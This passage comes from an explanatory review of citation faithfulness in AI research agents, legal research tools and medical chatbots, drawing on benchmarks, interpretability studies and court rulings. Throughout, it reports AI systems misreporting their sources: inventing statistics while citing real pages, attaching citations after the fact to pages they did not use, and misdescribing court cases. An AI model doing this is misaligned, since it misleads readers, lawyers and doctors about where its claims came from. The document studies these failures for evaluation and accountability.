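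About 30% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were hallucinations, and nearly half were sentences with no citation. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up about 11% of the final report's errors. Its orchestrator sometimes cited internal notes by codes such as "Note: 02e74b", which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly cited real pages for precise but invented statistics. TrajectoryKit's reports nevertheless scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality.

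Ranking agents by citation recall can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the severity of their errors. Multiplying each agent's share of unsupported sentences by the share of its errors that were hallucinations gives a rough estimate of how many sentences contained a hallucination: 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. By this estimate, MS-Agent hallucinated less than AI-Q, although its citation recall was only half as high.

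### How an error travels

In one AI-Q run, a researcher wrote a note about Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software on Google's cloud. The note explained how to make a group of servers grow and shrink on a daily or weekly schedule, and included the commands. The researcher had invented the procedure and cited Google's real documentation, which does not contain those commands.

The orchestrator shortened the note to a general statement that the service offers "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities", and kept the link. The statement passed the orchestrator's own test because the note supported it. The error is also harder to catch in the shorter version, because it has no exact term to search for and the linked page is about a closely related feature. An engineer who searched the documentation for an invented command would find nothing and could suspect a mistake.

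The method could find where this error began only by testing the researcher separately. A developer who looked only at the orchestrator's input and output would have concluded that it was working properly.

### Two repairs

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with word-for-word snippets from the pages they cited. The other added a line to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

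| AI-Q version | Citation recall (± standard error) | Citation precision (± standard error) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

Each change raised recall by about five points with almost no effect on quality. The gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors, so chance could explain part of them. All versions answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the standard errors alone indicate.

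The instruction worked best on the error it described, sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60% of the total, so other kinds of citation error must have grown from about 22% to 47%. Many sentences probably gained a citation that didn't fully support them.

Hirsch and colleagues also warn that they could not separate the effect of a component's role from the effect of its model's strength. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator had the strongest model, and hallucinations made up a much smaller share of its errors than of the researcher's. The stronger model could explain this difference as well as the orchestrator's role could. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout and hallucinated at every stage, which fits the explanation based on model strength. Running one agent several times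 with the same model in every role would settle the question.

### Early errors in commercial agents

Commercial agents rarely provide complete logs, so in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the agents' steps from what the products' websites displayed. They gave six agents 100 questions, most of them chosen because two other agents had handled them badly. They called a claim misattributed if the cited page did not support it but another retrieved page did, and fabricated if no retrieved page supported it.

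| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 10.6% | 21.4% |

For each agent, between a third and two-thirds of errors were misattributions, which the agent could have fixed by linking to a page it had already retrieved. These figures cover claims in intermediate summaries as well as final reports.

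For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off later errors occurred in the first third of the research. This is compatible with the finding that most errors arise at the orchestrator, which writes the report at the end. Zhan and colleagues' 57% figure covers only errors that led to others, and early errors have more time to do that. A link missing from the final draft is counted as an orchestrator error but causes no later ones.

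Agents may also lose information when they choose which passages to use. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and found that, among highly relevant groups, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. An agent could therefore easily omit a qualification that only one page mentions. However, the measure exaggerates the difference between small and large groups, because a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, and large groups have more passages.

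### Citations added after the fact

Logs can also reveal when a cited page supports a claim but wasn't the claim's source. In one example from Hirsch and colleagues, an orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food. Nothing the orchestrator had received supported two parts of its sentence, but the cited page discussed some of the same points. Those parts may have come from the model's training data. A reader who opened the link would have found partial support and assumed that the agent had read the page closely.

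Wallat and colleagues describe this as post-rationalization. To test for it, they gave Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer questions from documents, a question and five passages. They copied a few words from a statement in its answer that had a citation, added them to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The original source was still there, so a model that cites what it used would be unlikely to switch to the altered passage. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for another statement.

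Khan and Bhuyan showed in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) that the 55% is probably meaningless, because a model that has cited a passage for one statement will often cite it again, whatever anyone adds. They repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted only citations attached to the same claim. For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on questions about Wikipedia articles and in 3% on questions about other web text.

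In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably better at citing, and one was slightly worse. The rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited, so the training did not encourage better citing.

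When a citation moves to the altered passage, it shows that the model picked its source by matching words, but the answer may not have come from memory. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so the model may also have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge.

Changing the fact itself is a more direct test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, such as a year, everywhere it appeared in the passages. The model's answer then showed whether it had used the passages (the new number) or its memory (the old one). If the 12% on the asthma page were changed to 31%, an agent that still wrote "12%" and linked to the page could not have taken the figure from it.

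Across six open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Among the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

The rate also depends on how believable the change is. The largest Qwen model kept the old year in 8.5% of cases when the researchers changed it by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they changed it by more than a century. About a quarter of the model's answers gave the new number but included an objection that the source seemed wrong. Nobody has run this test on a current commercial model, partly because the researchers' wider analysis needs internal probabilities that companies do not release.

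### Inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it writes, as van Dort and Heuss did in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to add a citation only when the document supported the answer. They then copied the output of individual components from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect:

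Score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) ÷ (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

D is how strongly the model favors an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a period, which ends the sentence. Suppose D is 4 in the run with the relevant document and −2 in the run with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's output from the first run into the second raises D from −2 to 1, the score is 3 ÷ 6, so that component restores half of the difference.

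No single component of the model controlled citation. When the model was given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, its early layers detected that "Uganda" appeared in both. Middle layers combined this with other signals, and late layers made the model more likely to write either a bracket, which opens a citation, or a period, which ends the sentence without one. Disrupting one middle component removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring one usually recovered only 10% to 30%.

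The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose its citations partly by matching names, in a process separate from the one that produces the answer.

They changed the strength of these components and confirmed that this affects citation. Amplifying some of them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions with several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

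The test may have encouraged name matching. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts about other subjects, so a shared name was enough to identify the relevant document. A page about Uganda that does not mention its capital would better test whether the model checks for the answer. The researchers also did not map how the model produces its answers, so they could not show directly that the two processes are separate.

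In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) also edited passages to contradict a model's memory, for example by naming Rome where the model would answer "Paris". The model then had to give one of the two answers.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the changed passage on 63.7% of 113 questions it had already answered from memory, and followed its memory on 31.0%. When the researchers shuffled the passage's words, it followed the passage only 31.9% of the time. The model may therefore use the passage's meaning when it answers, even if it relies on matching names when it cites. On a second set of questions it followed the passage 94.2% of the time, so how much a model relies on memory can vary with the questions.

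Yu and colleagues then compared the model's internal state when it read matching and conflicting passages. The size of the difference predicted which source the model would follow, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But changing the internal state by a set amount, without regard to direction, altered none of 110 answers. A change of the same size along the main direction in which the two states differed switched 24 of the 110 from memory to the passage and had little effect on other answers. A signal that shows developers when a model is ignoring its sources may therefore not help them correct it.

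These experiments depend on a conflict between the model's memory and the passage. Yu and colleagues state that they cannot tell which of the two an answer came from when they agree. Correct claims with supported citations arise in those cases of agreement.

### When the origin of a claim matters

A reader can check a claim's fidelity without knowing where the model got it, but the origin matters for other uses of a citation.

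| Use of the citation | Does it matter whether the model used the page? |
|---|---|
| Confirming that a source supports the claim | No |
| Finding out why the agent gave an answer | Yes. Removing or correcting the page might not change the answer. |
| Keeping a regular report up to date | Yes. The agent might repeat an old figure after the page changes. |
| Crediting or paying publishers | Yes. The page might have contributed nothing. |
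| Judging the strength of the evidence | Yes. The agent might have looked only for a page that agreed with it. |

The last use carries the most risk for readers. Suppose a model learned in training that the asthma drug cuts attacks by 12%, and its search returns three trials, two of which found no effect. If the agent writes the 12% from memory and then cites the one trial that agrees, the citation is correct and supports the claim. But readers will think the figure came from the search, which mostly contradicted it.

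## Misreported sources in law and medicine

In law and medicine, an expert can usually check whether a cited source supports a claim. Mistakes can also have serious consequences. A judge can fine a lawyer who misdescribes a case, and a doctor who trusts a misreported trial may choose the wrong treatment.

### Commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate the US legal research market, and both sell AI tools that answer questions from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions to three of these tools. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not pick the ones the tools answered worst.

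| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, a federal court region, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case establishes that absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels is theft? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a particular case? |

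The researchers scored every answer by hand and checked the sources of the correct ones. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is "grounded". A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is "misgrounded", and a "yes" with no citation is "ungrounded". An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool did not answer the question or cited nothing.

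To test the scoring, a second person rated 48 of the answers without seeing the first ratings. The two raters agreed on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Tool (March–May 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
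| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 | nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI seems about as reliable as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer, as the last column, calculated from the others, shows. Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without any documents, and it hallucinated more often than the legal tools. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one error made a whole answer fail.

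These percentages combine false answers with misgrounded ones, and the researchers checked the sources only of correct answers, so the percentages don't measure how often the tools misreported their sources. An answer could also fail even if it reported its source faithfully. For example, Lexis+ AI described the legal test for abortion restrictions using a real case that is still valid, but that case relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

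Many of the published examples are plain misreporting, though:

| Claim in the tool's answer | What happened in the cited case |
|---|---|
| A California court found a ban on running a grocery store in a building potentially unenforceable. (Westlaw) | The court reversed a trial judge who had found it unenforceable. |
| A federal appeals court recognized a sentencing law as unconstitutional. (Westlaw) | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected the argument. |
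| A court recognized players' rights to what they create in the game *Second Life*. (Westlaw) | The court was describing an announcement by the game's maker. |
| Camping on state land without permission is a crime in Missouri. (Lexis+ AI) | The court struck down the law that made it a crime. |

Judges usually set out the parties' arguments, the lower court's decision and the disputed law before giving their own ruling, so all four claims probably resemble something in the cited opinion. The tools mistakenly presented another person's position, or a law the court rejected, as the outcome. A checker who finds the matching passage and stops there could easily approve the claim.

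Magesh and colleagues also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool cited a real 2010 decision by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case exists. They think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

The tools have changed since the test, so LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution. The results are still cited as if they were current. In June 2026, for example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quoted the 17% to 33% range in the present tense.

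### Court decisions on AI errors

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The total was about three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in December 2025. Most entries involve people without a lawyer, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

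The total includes several kinds of error. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* labels invented cases "fabricated" and has separate labels for false quotations and misrepresented cases. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains that another category covers outdated law. One decision can have several labels.

| Decision | Who used AI | Invented cases | False quotations | Misrepresented cases | Outcome |
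|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Lawyer | 10 | 1 | 7 | $5,000 fine |
| *Neal v. Frayer* (2025) | Lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | Warning |
| *Vechtel v. Gershoni* (Israel, 2025) | Self-represented | 0 | 1 | 1 | Motion denied |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* (2025) | Lawyer | 0 | 1 | 0 | Lawyer had to file the order in other pending cases |
| *Matter of Matos* (2025) | Lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | Public censure |

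*Mata v. Avianca* became famous for the cases that ChatGPT made up, but by Charlotin's count the filings also misrepresented case law seven times. In *Neal v. Frayer*, Charlotin found more misrepresented cases than invented ones. The last three decisions involved no invented cases. Charlotin lists three misrepresented cases and nothing else for *Matter of Matos*, and the lawyer still received a public censure. For the Israeli plaintiff, Charlotin lists one false quotation and one misrepresentation. These five decisions illustrate the labels but are too few to show how common each kind of error is. Readers who want to count them can download the database as a spreadsheet.

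### Two rulings from Delaware

AI has misdescribed real court cases for a man without a lawyer and for a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, has ruled on both incidents.

The first ruling, *An v. Archblock*, came in April 2025. The petitioner, who represented himself, had asked the court to make the other side hand over evidence, a process called discovery. His motion cited both invented and real cases. It cited one of the real ones, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, twice and credited it with the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery."

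The defendants objected that the motion "fabricates authority that does not exist", and Will checked the citations. According to the letter opinion (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant for contempt and did not contain the sentence, which Will could not find in any other case either. The motion also cited another real case, *Terramar*, for a point about discovery, but that case was about a motion to dismiss and did not involve discovery.

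In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, the petitioner admitted using AI but insisted that he had confirmed every citation, a claim that the law firm Morris James (2025) describes as inaccurate in its summary of the case. Vice Chancellor Will denied the motion because of the false citations. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) set conditions for his later filings. Will did not fine him, but she warned that further failures could lead to penalties or the dismissal of his suit.

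The second case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, concerned advance payment of legal fees. On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained invented citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, blamed a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

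The correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a duty to act in a company's interest) almost always have a financial stake in the company's success. Will (2026) writes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* that this principle does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

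The defendants' lawyers pointed out the remaining errors. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that they should have discussed the matter with him before going to the judge, and insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real case, but it did not support the arguments.

In July, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not penalize them. The lawyer had to describe how he used the tool, who checked the citations, whether he had read the cases before filing the correction, and why he had kept the false statements. The firm had to provide its AI policies and describe its safeguards.

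Will gave her decision on 13 November. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool he was testing for the firm, and had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. His clients had already won the point the brief argued. According to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, Charlotin told the news agency AFP that this sometimes happens because the lawyer's side is right on the merits.

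### Medical answers and their sources

Doctors face a similar problem with AI answers to medical questions. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a program called SourceCheckup. Seven models answered 800 common health questions, and the program had an AI judge decide whether the cited sources supported the statements in each answer. The judge checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

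Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own sources, and some contradicted them. Even with web search, GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, left about 30% of its statements unsupported and nearly half of its answers not fully supported.

Those last two figures imply that the errors cluster. If the unsupported 30% of statements were spread at random, about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. If all the answers were about the same length, roughly 60% of the statements in the faulty ones lacked support. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in a medical answer therefore has good reason to check the rest.

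In an earlier version of the study, the AI judge, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Doctors' assessments also supported the published results. The 88% agreement is good, but if most of the disagreements were errors in the same direction, the true share of unsupported statements could be well above or below 30%.

*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reviews early tests of these agents in medicine and draws most of its evidence from other researchers. In the most relevant test, Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a literature review on dermatology. Experts could identify about 95% of the references in the report by OpenAI's Deep Research, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Yet more than half of the report's cited statements misrepresented the source or contained at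 least one subtle inaccuracy. The agent misinterpreted results, cited papers out of context and added details that the papers did not contain.

About half of the references from the Google and Perplexity agents had invented authors or titles, an older kind of mistake that is surprising in agents that search the web. The test covers one topic and agents from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the size of these differences.

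Wong and colleagues describe another test, in which agents reviewed research on using eye examinations to detect disease elsewhere in the body. Non-expert readers could hardly tell the OpenAI agent's draft from a person's work, and factual errors, such as claims about trials that never took place, looked harmless to them. But when Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent for signs that predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy, it produced a table of evidence in under eight minutes, and they found no errors when they checked every entry against the original papers.

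More recent medical audits are harder to compare. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (2026) tests six AI systems that write whole research papers, using data from a US health survey, and checks their citations with a program. The September 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews seems to be the most recent large measurement of whether sources support health claims. In that study, more than 40% of cited statements lacked support.

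*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) argues that in medicine, a source must suit the person asking as well as support the claim. A source that supports the claim may still be too old or describe patients unlike that person. The paper's proposed framework for judging sources has not yet been validated.

### Which errors people catch

The court cases show that misreported sources can get past several professionals. In *Leiske*, the brief went through a junior lawyer, a paralegal and the lawyer who signed it. In a January opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described AI errors that got past two lawyers from different offices. Neither had read the cases cited in the document, and the judge's staff found the errors.

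Someone can correct some of the errors in a draft without reading its sources. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

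Opponents or judges found the errors in these cases because they had a reason to read the sources. A medical review or an answer to a patient usually has no such opponent, so similar errors there may go unnoticed for longer.

Court cases cannot show how often these errors happen, because nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many misdescribed cases went unnoticed. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's explanation that the database covers only court decisions, not every fake citation or use of AI in filings. The number of entries tripled in ten months, but that could reflect wider use of AI, more alert judges or better tracking, as well as more errors.

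The database probably also overrepresents invented cases, because they are much easier to find than real cases that were misreported. Anyone can look up a case name, and a program can do it in seconds. In medicine, Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fake ones. Checking whether those references supported the sentences citing them would have required reading the cited papers.

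An invented case is also strong evidence that someone used AI carelessly. A misdescribed case is weaker evidence, because lawyers overstated what precedents supported long before chatbots existed. A judge who finds a misdescribed case may reject the argument without mentioning AI, and the ruling would then never enter the database. In *Mata*, *An* and *Leiske*, the misdescribed cases appeared alongside invented citations, which may have prompted people to check the rest. Courts don't get that warning when a brief misdescribes real cases but invents none.

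## How reliable the automatic checkers are

Most large studies of AI agents rely on AI judges, because people could not check tens of thousands of claims by hand, but the result can vary several-fold depending on the judge. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, gave three AI judges the same 11,943 claims, taken from answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited YouTube videos. Each judge compared the claims with the videos' transcripts, titles and descriptions. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 flagged far more than Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because it rejected more claims as overstated.

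### How the judges work

Some judges are entailment classifiers, such as HallOumi, which Agnoli and colleagues used on Google's AI Overviews. HallOumi returns a probability that a passage supports a claim. Cited pages were often too long for it, so the researchers split them into windows of 1,600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 200. A sentence passed if HallOumi returned a probability of at least 50% that any one of the windows supported it.

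Other judges are general language models with written instructions. They can read several whole pages at once, choose among more than two verdicts and quote the evidence for each. Their performance depends on the prompt. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) added nine worked examples to the instructions, and 11 of the 12 models they tested did better.

Splitting an answer into single claims before judging it can also leave out some of its facts. Xu and colleagues had two people check the claims that Grok had extracted from 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but Grok had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The judge never checked facts that Grok missed, so the study's 11.0% rate of inconsistent claims does not cover them.

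### What the judges miss

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined human-labelled examples from seven datasets, half of them supported by their sources and half not. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained to tell the two apart scored only about 80%, while guessing would score about 50%. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested as judges, but the older models' errors are still instructive.

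Published error rates suggest that, on questions written by experts, GPT-4 with a plain prompt accepted about 66% of unsupported claims and rejected 16% of supported ones. TRUE, the classifier that checks citations in ALCE, accepted 36% of unsupported claims and rejected 55% of supported ones. Their overall scores were almost the same (56.5% and 54.5%), but the same agent would have looked much more faithful to its sources when checked by GPT-4 than by TRUE.

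Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. In about two-thirds of them, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to make an inference that people make naturally. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract.

Missing text still causes errors, whether researchers shorten the pages, as Onweller and colleagues did, or cannot get the full text. Xu and colleagues had only the visible part of 262 paywalled pages, so a claim based on the hidden part could count as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues could not read 11.7% of the pages that Overviews cited. Hirsch and colleagues left out tables, so their error rates do not cover the numbers in a report's tables.

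A judge can also have all the text and fail to combine facts from different parts of it. Suppose the asthma page gave the number of participants at the top and the 12% several thousand words later. No 1,600-token window would contain both facts, so HallOumi could easily reject the correct sentence "In a trial of 200 adults, the drug cut attacks by 12%." Seo and colleagues found a related weakness in MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. It did much worse than the best model in their test, OpenAI's o1, on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. Training on artificial examples of such claims reduced the problem.

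### Ambiguous claims

Some claims have no single right verdict, but researchers who test judges often score them as if they did. Seo and colleagues gathered 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and had four language models judge each one. When a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and three AI judges all found its reasoning sound, people inspected the claim. Of the 344 claims they inspected, they concluded that 117 were mislabeled (6.7% of the full set) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).

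The table shows the main kinds of ambiguity, with examples about the asthma drug.

| Kind | Share of ambiguous claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The page names "Dr. Lee", and the report names "Dr. Anna Lee". |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The report calls the drug "effective", which could mean several things. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The page mentions salbutamol, and the report uses its American name, albuterol. |
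| Numerical | 10.1% | The page gives 12.3%, and the report gives 12%. |

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck fell from second of nine to fifth, behind o1 and two open-weight reasoning models. Claims labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while those labelled supported rose slightly, which suggests that the original annotators were more often too strict than too lenient.

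The new ranking may favor large language models, because people looked only at labels that conflicted with such models' verdicts. A wrong label that matched the verdicts of all four models would have stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models could still benefit.

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people assess a sample of the same claims. The last column below gives each result's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the sample size.

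| Study | Judge | Sample | Possible verdicts | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 claims | 5 | 98% | 93–99% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi | 100 statements | 2 | 81% | 72–87% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | 6 | 76% | 63–86% |

The 98% probably overstates the judge's accuracy because it gives the judge's five labels equal weight. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 claims for each label, although the judge had labelled 84.6% of all claims Clear. Weighted by how common each label was, the judge's accuracy was 95.6%, and both of its errors were too lenient. People confirmed 19 of the 20 Clear verdicts, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 24% for that label. If 5% of the claims the judge accepted lacked support, the overall rate of inconsistent claims would be about 15.5%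 instead of 11.0%.

Other evidence also suggests that Grok is lenient. In the video study, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with human annotators less often than the other two judges did. It accepted 14 claims that one annotator had marked unsupported and flagged 6 that the same annotator had marked supported. The video study used different prompts and sources from Xu's, so this only weakly suggests that Xu's figure is too low.

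HallOumi, by contrast, tended to be too strict. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with people, it rejected a statement that the person had accepted. Part of the gap between the two studies of AI Overviews may therefore exist because one used a lenient checker and the other used a strict one.

Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge a harder task than HallOumi's. It had to choose among six labels, and labeling a citation missing when the annotators had labeled it incomplete counted as an error. Its score of 76% is therefore not clearly worse than HallOumi's 81%. All 50 sentences came from AI-Q, so the judge's accuracy on sentences from the other two agents is unknown.

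*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of expert and automatic checks on reports by deep research agents. Experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed the same claims in scientific reports. They agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant to it. Gemini was usually more lenient than the experts. Reports from one agent, Elicit, caused many of the disagreements, and excluding those reports raised agreement to 75% and 81%.

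Some validations provide little evidence of a judge's accuracy. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge but do not report how often they agreed with it. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores for report quality along with its reasons, then marked 97.5% of the scores as "reasonable". People who have just read a plausible reason for a score are likely to accept it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used a stronger design, in which three people independently labelled 200 examples for each of the judge's five tasks.

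### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can be misleading when most claims belong in one category. If 95% of claims have support, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The 100 statements that Agnoli's coders checked can serve as an example.

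| | HallOumi accepts | HallOumi rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder accepts | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Coder rejects | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The coders and HallOumi agreed on 81 statements. If they had accepted statements at random, at rates of 67% and 54%, they would have agreed on about 51% of them (0.67 × 0.54 + 0.33 × 0.46). Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or 0.61. A judge that accepted everything would have a kappa of 0.

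The kappa between two people shows how well defined the task is. In Hirsch's study, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.71 before a third person settled their disagreements, and the judge's kappa with the settled labels was 0.62. The judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, although 50 sentences are too few to measure the difference precisely. Xu's annotators had a kappa of 0.94, perhaps because their labels were defined more strictly. Agnoli's two coders judged separate sets of statements, so their agreement is unknown.

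Even experts' judgments can be a poor standard for testing automatic checkers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged between 24% and 49% of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents disputed labels with evidence and the specialists decided who was right. Checking claims against the scientific literature, as they did, is harder than checking one cited page, but when an automatic checker and a person disagree about a difficult claim, the person may be wrong.

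### Correcting for a judge's errors

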